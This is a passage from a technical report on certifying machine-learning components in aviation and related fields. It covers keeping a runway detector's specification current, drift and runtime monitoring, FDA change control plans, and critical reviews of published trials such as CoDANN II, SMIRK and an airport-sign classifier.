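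Knowledge bases and rules are well suited to decisions that depend on facts the system already has. A reviewer can read a rule about a speed limit, trace it to the law and test speeds above and below the limit. If the car breaks the limit, an investigator can find the rule responsible. Other parts of traffic law are harder to encode. A duty to drive with due care contains no threshold, so an engineer has to choose one, and the rule then describes the engineer's interpretation of the law.

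The main objection is that a program can check rules only over the concepts somebody chose to encode. The repaired runway rules are complete and consistent over all eight cases, yet they would guide a crew to a closed runway. Adding "the runway is open" as a fourth condition doubles the table to sixteen cases and exposes the problem, but nothing in the original eight suggests adding it. Showing a system's reasoning to its users has the same limit. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial intends crews to be able to trace the reasoning of the cockpit decision aid it is developing. A pilot who sees the reasoning can reject a bad step but may not notice a missing consideration.

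Data sets also have this weakness, but it is harder to see in them. A pilot can read three rules and ask about closed runways, but is unlikely to notice that closed runways are missing from 100,000 images.

The other difficulty is that the facts the rules use may come from a network. "The width fits" is easy to read, but the system checks it using corners that the learned component marked, so wrongly marked corners can satisfy it. The position check is stronger evidence because satellite navigation doesn't share the camera's errors. Rules can therefore describe in readable form when the runway system should show guidance, but finding the runway in the image still depends on the training data.

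## Keeping the description current

Developers revise the rules and the data while they train the component. Both need further revision after it enters service, because airports, cameras and timetables keep changing.

### What training reveals

In its worked example for the safety assessment, EASA has developers look for parts of the operational design domain where errors cluster, then change the system's design or limit its use. The right response depends on the cause of the errors. Adding suitable data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, but cannot eliminate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise.

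Suppose the runway component fails in 4% of twilight approaches, and the team doubles the number of twilight approaches in the training set. If the failure rate falls to 2%, the component probably lacked examples, and the team can collect more. If it stays near 4%, noise in the dark images is a likelier cause, and the team may need a different camera setting or a narrower range of sun heights. The labellers may also have disagreed about where the corners are in dim light, in which case the team has to revise the labelling instructions and relabel the images.

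### Derived requirements and the safety assessment

Suppose the team tries the camera first and lengthens the twilight exposure from 5 to 20 milliseconds. No system requirement mentions exposure, so this is a derived requirement. If rough air turns the aeroplane's nose at three degrees a second, the picture moves across the sensor at 150 pixels a second. The blur during one exposure is then

150 × 0.005 ≈ 0.8 pixels before the change, and 150 × 0.020 = 3 pixels after it

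The operational design domain allows only two pixels of blur. The new setting improves calm twilight approaches but puts rough ones outside the conditions the component was designed for. The data team could easily miss this if all its twilight flights were in calm air.

Two of EASA's objectives address this problem. DA-08 requires evidence that derived requirements have reached the system and safety engineers. DA-09 requires evidence that the applicant has validated each one and worked out its effect on the safety assessment and the system requirements. The engineers identify which function the requirement supports and how severe a failure of that function would be. In this case, they might limit the exposure to 10 milliseconds, which keeps the blur to 1.5 pixels, and accept a smaller gain in twilight.

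Both objectives depend on someone recognising that a decision is a requirement. An engineer who changes the exposure in a settings file may think of it as tuning rather than as changing a requirement.

### Versions that belong together

After a few such changes, the team has several versions to keep track of. EASA's objective CM-01 calls for configuration management, which means identifying each item, controlling changes to it and keeping old versions retrievable. The objective covers the collected data, the three data sets used for the final model and the tools that transformed the data.

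The team also needs a baseline, a list of the versions that belong together. For example, it might show that model 3.2 came from training run 118, which used data set 12, and that this data set was labelled using version 6 of the instructions, written for version 5 of the operational design domain. Without this list, a team could train on labels that follow one rule and test on labels that follow another, and the test would count correct answers as errors.

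Tools need the same care, because a new version of the cropping program can change every image. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises how DO-330, the aviation guidance on software tools, handles changes to a tool that an authority has already accepted. If nothing has changed, the applicant can reuse the tool. If only the tool's operating environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, and an analysis of the change determines how extensively.

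### A new marking style

Suppose airports begin painting a chequered band, 15 metres deep, just before the threshold line. On a three-degree approach, the front of the band appears about eight pixels from the line when the aircraft is 300 metres away, but only a quarter of a pixel from it at 9,000 metres. Up close, the component might mark the band as the start of the runway.

The table of operating conditions specifies "paved and painted", so a runway repainted to a new standard is still inside the domain as written. Someone on the team has to follow changes in airport standards, because the listed parameters don't capture this kind of change.

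The team should first run the approved model on approaches to repainted runways. If the model still meets its requirements, its parameters don't change and the earlier test results remain valid. The team only has to update the written description and add the new tests. If the model fails, the change affects everything in this table. The version numbers in it are invented.

| Item | What changes | What the team repeats |
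|---|---|---|
| Operational domain, version 3 to 4 | Runways with the band are included | Review by pilots and system engineers |
| Operational design domain, 5 to 6 | A new row lists marking styles | Specialist review, and a check against the operational domain |
| Component requirements, 8 to 9 | A derived requirement places the band outside the runway | Safety assessment |
| Labelling instructions, 6 to 7 | Labellers mark the line and ignore the band | A trial in which two people label the same images |
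| Data sets, 12 to 13 | Approaches to repainted runways are added | Checks on labels, coverage, proportions and separation of airports |
| Trained model, 3.2 to 4.0 | Any parameter may differ | All performance, stability and robustness tests, on old and new markings |
| Aircraft software, 3.2 to 4.0 | It contains the new parameters | Comparison with the trained model, timing, and tests with the real camera |
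| Limits of the input monitor, 2 to 3 | They reflect the new images | Measurement of missed errors and false alarms |

The tests on old markings are necessary because retraining can change the model's behaviour on runways it used to handle well. The team can easily replay its recorded approaches, but if it used the test results to decide how to retrain, it may need new recordings.

EASA publishes a table of which objectives apply again after each of four kinds of change. The closest to this case is a change of installation, such as approval for another airport. The applicant collects, labels and checks new data, then repeats most of the training and testing objectives, but EASA doesn't expect new derived requirements or another validation of the requirements. That may be reasonable for another airport with familiar markings, but the chequered band needs a new labelling rule, and an applicant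 who followed the table literally would skip the safety review of that rule.

### Monitoring and recording in service

EASA wants the system to monitor in service whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, its outputs stay within the expected performance, and its confidence is high enough. If the inputs leave the conditions in which the whole system can work, the system must alert the crew, who need a procedure for continuing safely.

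Monitoring individual images is not enough to detect drift, a gradual change in the conditions or in the component's performance. Suppose a new timetable raises the share of twilight approaches from 10% to 20%. Each approach is still within the permitted range. But if the component fails four times as often in twilight as in daylight, its overall failure rate rises by 23%:

(0.8 + 0.2 × 4) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 4) ≈ 1.23

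Objective SA-03 therefore requires the applicant to choose metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. The runway team could count twilight approaches each month. With 3,000 approaches a month, it would expect 300 at twilight. If approaches were independent, the count would exceed 350 by chance about once in 700 months. A count of 600 would clearly show that twilight approaches had become more common.

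Airlines use the recordings to monitor their operations, and the applicant uses them to check the assumptions behind the design. Investigators use them after an accident, so an airborne system also needs crash-resistant memory. The applicant should record a random sample of ordinary images as well as those that trigger an alarm, because otherwise it will have no examples of errors that the monitors missed.

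If the recordings reveal a problem, existing airworthiness rules require the manufacturer to investigate and to report potentially unsafe conditions. EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to act by a deadline. Guidance specific to learned components is less developed. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study based on published standards and expert interviews, concludes that practical guidance for the operating phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

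The team can also use service records to update an operational design domain derived from data, as Christensen and colleagues propose, but should test the component in each new condition before adding that condition to the domain.

### An image monitor and its error rates

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a small network that draws a box around the runway. One checks the aeroplane's position and attitude against the permitted approach. Another checks whether the image looks unusual. The third checks whether the network's internal values resemble those it produced for correct detections in training.

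The image monitor uses a simple algorithm:

1. For every training image, calculate brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each of the four properties.
3. Set a lower limit *Lₖ* and an upper limit *Uₖ* that cut off the extremes of each curve, for example the last 1%.
4. In flight, calculate the same four properties *sₖ* for each image *x*, and accept the image only if *Lₖ* ≤ *sₖ*(*x*) ≤ *Uₖ* for all four.

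The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, under a strict standard for how closely its box had to fit the runway. The percentages in this table are recalculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
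| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

In the recalculated figures, only the monitor of internal values clearly separated wrong results from correct ones. The image monitor rejected both at almost the same rate on these images, so it was hardly better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate catches. But the catches of several monitors that rejected images at random would also add up.

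The image monitor rejected 19% of all images. If its limits had cut off 1% at each end, it should have rejected at most 8% of images like those in training. The training images showed only 22 runways, so the images it rejected as unfamiliar may often have just shown a different airport.

The image monitor did much better on damaged images. Dario and colleagues altered the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness but left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the position monitor could not detect the damage. With the strongest defocus blur, the network was wrong on 62% of the images, and the image monitor rejected every image. But an image taken from a steeply banked aeroplane on a clear day may have ordinary brightness and contrast, in which case only the position monitor would reject it.

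With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the image monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors. This blur mostly moves pixels short distances, which probably changes the four properties very little. In the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected 94% of the images that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is fairly rare in practice, but they conclude that systems with these monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

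### Checking what the model has found

An image can satisfy every listed condition and still lack the features that the model relies on. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor to detect such images. Their network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. They expressed each description as a combination of at most eight of 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns that appeared about equally often in images from four different sources as content, such as runway edges, and the rest as style, such as the colours of one satellite service.

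The monitor looks for 34 of these patterns in a summary of the image and calculates

probability that the image is usable = σ( *b* + Σ *βⱼ* · *aⱼ* )

Here *aⱼ* is 1 if pattern *j* is present and 0 if not, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The constant *b* cannot be positive and the weights *βⱼ* cannot be negative, so the monitor treats an image as unusable unless it detects enough evidence to the contrary. Given one image with a runway and one without, it scores the first higher about 96% of the time.

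This is a good result with few patterns, and a reviewer can look at the patches that activate each one. But the unusable test pictures were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test therefore measured whether the monitor detects a missing runway, which is easier than detecting that the network has marked the wrong strip. The network placed 82% of its weight on content patterns and had a median error of 1.9 pixels. A version trained from scratch placed 80% there but had a median error of 3.2 pixels, so relying on the right kind of feature doesn't guarantee an accurate answer.

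### Approving changes in aviation and medicine

Because EASA does not accept components that learn in flight, developers retrain the model on the ground, repeat the work for the affected objectives and seek approval for the new version. American medical regulators let manufacturers get approval for some changes before making them.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. The manufacturer submits the plan with the application for the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission each time. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) describes the three parts of a plan in an account of the FDA's parallel draft for all medical devices. The examples below are invented and concern a detector of diabetic eye disease.

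| Part of the plan | Required content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it | Accept pictures from one new camera, because clinics are replacing the old one |
| Modification Protocol | Methods, steps and acceptance criteria set in advance | Retrain with pictures from five clinics, then reach 85% sensitivity on each camera |
| Impact Assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Accuracy on the old camera may fall, so keep the old version if it does |

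For a plan with several changes, the FDA's draft guidance recommends a table linking each change to the relevant parts of the protocol. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the draft limits a plan to "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

The FDA issued the current version of its final guidance for AI-enabled devices on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, which notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable. Other countries may follow, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical-device regulators has finalised principles for adopting predetermined change control plans. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a separate discussion paper on devices that use generative models and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after sale.

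A similar plan could suit the runway component if the team already knew about the chequered band, because the team could describe the change, the new images and the pass marks in advance. It could not list a marking style that nobody had invented yet, and "any new marking" would be too broad for a plan limited to specific changes. The benefit would also be smaller than in medicine, because the plan would remove the wait for a new approval but the team would still have to show that the retrained model misleads the crew no more than once in 100,000 approaches.

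### Wrong answers on familiar images

Some engineers hope that monitoring can make up for an incomplete description. Nobody can list every strange scene, but a monitor might detect that a scene is strange and withdraw the guidance. The results on damaged images support this hope, though they also include a considerable number of false alarms.

Monitors can let through wrong answers on ordinary images. With all three monitors running, Dario and colleagues' system accepted 59% of the ordinary test images, and the network was wrong on more than one in six of those. For example, the runway component might mark a parallel taxiway instead of the runway on a clear day. The aeroplane would be in the right place, the image would have normal brightness, and the network's internal values might look just as they do for a runway.

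Monitors can also inherit mistakes from the description. The monitor of internal values learns from detections that match the labels. If the labels mark the end of the tarmac instead of the threshold line, those detections contain the same error, and the monitor will not flag it in flight. The team could correct this by revising the labelling instructions, but no alarm would prompt them to do so.

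To find such errors, the team needs correct answers that don't come from the training data. After each flight, it could compare the marked corners with surveyed runway positions and the aeroplane's recorded position. This would expose a consistent labelling mistake within a few flights, but rare errors would take much longer to find. A fleet of 100 aeroplanes making four approaches a day each would need about two years to complete the 300,000 failure-free approaches needed to meet the safety requirement.

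## Trials on whole systems

Several teams have published attempts to take a learned component from a statement of its function to test results. Their systems look for other aircraft, estimate bearing wear, read airport signs and brake for pedestrians. The teams covered different parts of this process, and their evidence is usually weakest where the description of intended behaviour depends on data.

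### Looking for other aircraft

EASA and Daedalean worked on a traffic detector from July 2020 to May 2021, in a project called CoDANN II. Cima and colleagues describe a system that uses a camera in an aeroplane's nose to find nearby aircraft, including those without equipment that broadcasts their position. The system gives this information to a pilot in one version and to a computer that flies the aeroplane alone in the other.

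If the detector fails without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course, the failure is classed as hazardous in the first version and catastrophic in the second. The public report omits the resulting assurance levels because they are confidential. A hazardous failure normally requires assurance level B, which EASA does not yet accept for a learned component. The classification assumes that pilots will watch for traffic as carefully as they would without the detector, which may be optimistic.

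The description limits the detector to daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground, with up to 60 degrees of bank. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel picture into at least 54 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and the network draws a box around any aircraft in a tile. Conventional software then links the boxes from successive pictures into tracks. Engineers can therefore use the usual methods to specify how the system handles time and motion, but the network still has to learn from data what an aircraft looks like.

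Cima and colleagues want those data to cover properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast, as well as altitude and time of day. Their examples show why this is needed, since in one a helicopter fills a single pixel of the image and in another the network consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. They give no failure rate for the network, but they assume it is known in their plan for analysing the tracking software.

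EASA and Daedalean write that their two projects together covered every step of the W-shaped process. The first concentrated on data and generalisation for a landing aid, and the second on running a finished network in the traffic detector. Neither product went through the whole process in public. The partners also deferred work on retraining after approval.

### Estimating the life of bearings

EASA and the American avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace published the report on their ForMuLA project in April 2023. The project's network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Technicians use the estimate on the ground to plan maintenance, so no crew acts on it in flight. But too long an estimate could leave a worn bearing in service.

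The project tried to describe behaviour with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving a statement about a whole region of inputs. For example, engineers could require that stronger vibration never lengthens the estimate:

if *v*′ ≥ *v*, then *f*(*v*′, *u*) ≤ *f*(*v*, *u*)

Here *v* is the vibration and *u* is all the other measurements. Engineers can write this without knowing the true life of any bearing. It is only a partial specification, because a network that always output "500 hours" would satisfy it.

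According to EASA, formal methods and supporting statistical techniques provided evidence on data quality, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. The partners acknowledge the tools need more development before they can handle models with many inputs. A camera image supplies far more inputs than a set of bearing measurements, so the tools would be much harder to apply to the runway component.

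A proof also cannot reveal a missing requirement, a limit that Collins Aerospace (2023) noted for structural test coverage in a set of slides.

### Reading airport signs

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argued that a low-criticality learned system can meet every existing objective if its developers follow certain working practices. This is easier at level D than at level C because level D has no requirement for low-level requirements, so developers don't have to trace the network's parameters.

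In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues then attempted level C. Their system uses a camera on a taxiing aeroplane to find and read airport signs. It could warn the crew, or brake, if the aeroplane were about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. A version for fully autonomous taxiing would need level A or B, and the team left it for later.

The team treated the data sets as high-level software requirements and the trained networks as low-level ones. With this mapping, every document that DO-178C calls for has a counterpart. But if the network is its own low-level requirement, any error in the network is also an error in the requirement, and only tests against the high-level requirements can expose it.

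The written data requirements specify three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which make 1,296 combinations. The published table linking requirements to data lists 552 images, so more than half the combinations have no image. The weather labels add up to only 480, which suggests that 72 images have no weather label.

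The ranges look odd, and a pilot reviewing the table would probably have objected to them. The images are taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign, and an aeroplane taxiing at 20 knots covers 16 metres in about 1.6 seconds, which leaves little time to brake. The camera is also never more than two metres to the side of the sign's centreline, but signs stand beside the taxiway, so an aeroplane on the taxiway's centreline would normally pass much farther to one side.

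To reach level C, Dmitriev and colleagues ran two networks in parallel, each developed only to level D. Different people built the networks in different programming languages, and each was trained on images from a different flight simulator. A monitor passed on a result only if both networks identified the same sign and their bounding boxes overlapped enough.

The team set the minimum overlap at 0.32 of the total area the boxes cover, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size can then share slightly less than half their area and still count as agreeing. The team did not base the limit on an analysis of how inaccurate a box can be before it misleads the crew. The paper also gives the standard deviation of the overlaps as 0.54, which is an error because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The fitted curve implies about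 0.15.

The newer network reached an average precision of 100% on its test images. Even if all 552 images in the table had been independent test images with no errors, they could only support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 180. The safety argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. The team does not report this, though it does report how much the two networks' boxes differ.

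Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives. They met 14 directly and four by testing the model instead of the final program. They justified the other five by the architecture, though their table leaves one of these to conventional analysis that they did not carry out. The other four of these five concern derived requirements, traceability and two kinds of test coverage. The second network and the monitor therefore compensate for traceability that is still missing.

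### Braking for pedestrians

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars that exists only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and a complete safety case built with AMLAS. The car should brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. When radar detects an object in the car's path, the learned component uses the camera image to check whether the object is a person.

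The team identified two hazards for SMIRK but did not assign it an assurance level of the kind used in aviation. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, someone could be killed, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something other than a pedestrian, that could also be fatal, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

Borg and colleagues kept the description manageable by choosing very simple conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The radar triggers the camera at a warning time of four seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres. This is consistent with the requirement to recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. The component must also miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make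 no more than one false detection per 1,000 images.

The 93% figure comes from the worked example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK, but did not derive it from the hazards.

The data come from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with plain shapes such as cubes and spheres. The simulator supplied exact labels. The team used three of the eight human figures for development, two for internal tests and three for final verification. With this split, the network never trained on a child, and the final test measures whether it can recognise one. Splitting by figure separates development data from test data much better than dividing up the frames of one film.

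The SMIRK team used the simulator's catalogue to decide which types of pedestrian could appear on the road, so the data were bound to include every type. Because all the children in the catalogue are boys and all the road workers are men, the data cannot fully meet SMIRK's requirement for fairness between the sexes.

The team chose a confidence threshold that gave one false detection per 1,000 images on 27,843 validation images, which equals the permitted limit and leaves no margin for new images. A second network, trained to reconstruct familiar images, flags those it reconstructs badly. It was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Once this network rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object permanently. This prevents some false braking, but if the network wrongly rejects a pedestrian in one image, the car will not brake for that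 person.

For tests of the whole system, Borg and colleagues listed six features of a scene with a pedestrian, which make 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 scenarios and state that these cover every pair of values. 25 scenarios are too few, because six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. In the published list, the only pedestrian who walks straight towards the car is a woman in business clothes, so no scenario has a child doing so.

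Another 13 scenarios test for false braking, but none has an object that stands still or starts out on the road. A box lying in the lane would have been an obvious case to include. The team also repeated all the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%, but changes that small would not make a moving box stationary.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator particularly limits the value of the examples without pedestrians, because a cube poorly represents a real object such as a deer. They also state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

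### Recognising lamps by their electrical behaviour

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) chose a component with much simpler inputs. Their system, ADIMA, measures the current and voltage of a device connected to an aircraft's computer to identify which colour of lamp it is. Cabin lighting would need level D and emergency lighting level A. The most serious error is mistaking another device for a lamp, which could start a fire.

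Luettig and colleagues applied both EASA's concept paper and the Overarching Properties to a system that identifies lamps. One network flags unfamiliar electrical curves and another identifies the lamp. Laboratory measurements of each lamp define the correct answers. They met EASA's key objectives, but many other objectives did not apply because EASA wrote them for systems that work with people. When they argued from the Overarching Properties, they found several "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim.

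In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues used the same properties to build a safety argument for an AI-assisted system that aligns an aeroplane with a runway. The system's function is similar to that of the invented runway component. In their safety assessments, they looked for failure conditions that arise from the nature of machine learning.

### What authorities have accepted

Medical regulators have already authorised learned components whose function the manufacturer could describe with one medical question, a defined group of patients and two numerical targets. The detector of diabetic eye disease is one example.

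Civil aviation is further behind. Luettig and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. The furthest documented step since then concerns a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Collins employee Cofer, describes how the company took it to the FAA. The function has level D because the pilot makes the decision.

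Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its data and training, and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, similar to EASA's certification review item, that records the agreed means of compliance. The issue paper establishes what evidence the FAA will accept, but it does not certify the equipment.

Collins chose a function that a conventional algorithm can already calculate, though with more computation. Engineers can therefore obtain correct answers without relying on the training data, as they can with collision-avoidance tables. Behaviour is easiest to verify when engineers can calculate what it should be. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker describing the project argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

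According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has also told manufacturers that their requirements should cover a finished model's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to changes in the input, as well as the completeness of the data. The FAA counts any output for an input inside the operational design domain as intended behaviour. Under that definition, marking a taxiway as the runway on a clear day would be intended behaviour, and only the requirements on error would rule it out.

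Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Ryan reported on EASA's pending rules and demonstrations of new systems, but mentioned no approved component.

### The trials compared

| System | Assurance level | How the team limited the task | Protection outside the network | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector (CoDANN II) | Not published | One image tile at a time | Conventional tracking, and a pilot in one version | No published failure rate |
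| Bearing life (ForMuLA) | None stated | One estimate, for maintenance | Used only on the ground | Proofs do not yet scale to large inputs |
| Airport signs | C, from two networks at D | Three airports, 10 to 16 metres | Comparison of two networks | Rate of shared errors unknown |
| SMIRK | None assigned | One pedestrian on an empty road | Radar, a check for unfamiliar images, simple rules | No real images |
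| ADIMA | D or A, depending on use | A short list of lamps | A check for unfamiliar curves | Doubts raised by its own safety argument |
| Cruising altitude | D | A function with a known algorithm | The pilot decides | Agreed method, but no reported certificate |

The sign classifier and SMIRK used only simulated images, so neither team has evidence of how well its networks would work with a real camera. The FAA's earlier landing study with Daedalean did include flight tests, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*.

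Every team narrowed the function, but in different ways. Collins and the ADIMA team chose tasks whose correct answers engineers can calculate or measure, which removes most of the difficulty of describing the intended behaviour. The sign and pedestrian teams restricted the surroundings, which reduces the number of images needed, but their networks still have to learn from examples what a sign or a person looks like. Restricting the surroundings can also make the function less useful, as the 16-metre limit does for a system meant to stop an aeroplane in time.

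The teams disagree about how much assurance a monitor can provide. Dmitriev and colleagues use one to justify level C for two networks developed to level D. Cima and colleagues argue that a monitor cannot generally replace assurance of the component itself, because recognising a dangerous situation may be as hard as the original task. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the component's failures, without showing that it does its job. They add that a safe fallback may not exist, since an aeroplane that stops on a runway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

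Their objection seems strong for the sign classifier, where the second network is as hard to verify as the first. The route to level C might also fail in Europe if EASA treated the two networks as one component, because EASA does not allow part of a component to have a lower level than the whole. A measured rate of shared errors would make the case much stronger.

The two teams that relied on simulation did not settle whether their data were representative. Neither compared its data with records of real operation, and the 2026 trial on collision-avoidance data had no such records either.

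Most of these reports come from people who built the system or work for its manufacturer, and none includes a service record. Most of the systems have a low assurance level or none. This is typical of the wider field, as Luettig and colleagues found only three applications whose failure would be hazardous in the 70 articles they analysed. The trials are good evidence that a team can write requirements for data, link them to images and organise the results into an argument, but they provide little evidence of how often such a component would fail in daily use.

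Publishing the details makes the evidence more useful. Readers can see from SMIRK's list of scenarios that a child walking towards the car is missing. The public version of CoDANN II leaves out its fault trees, so nobody outside the project can check them.
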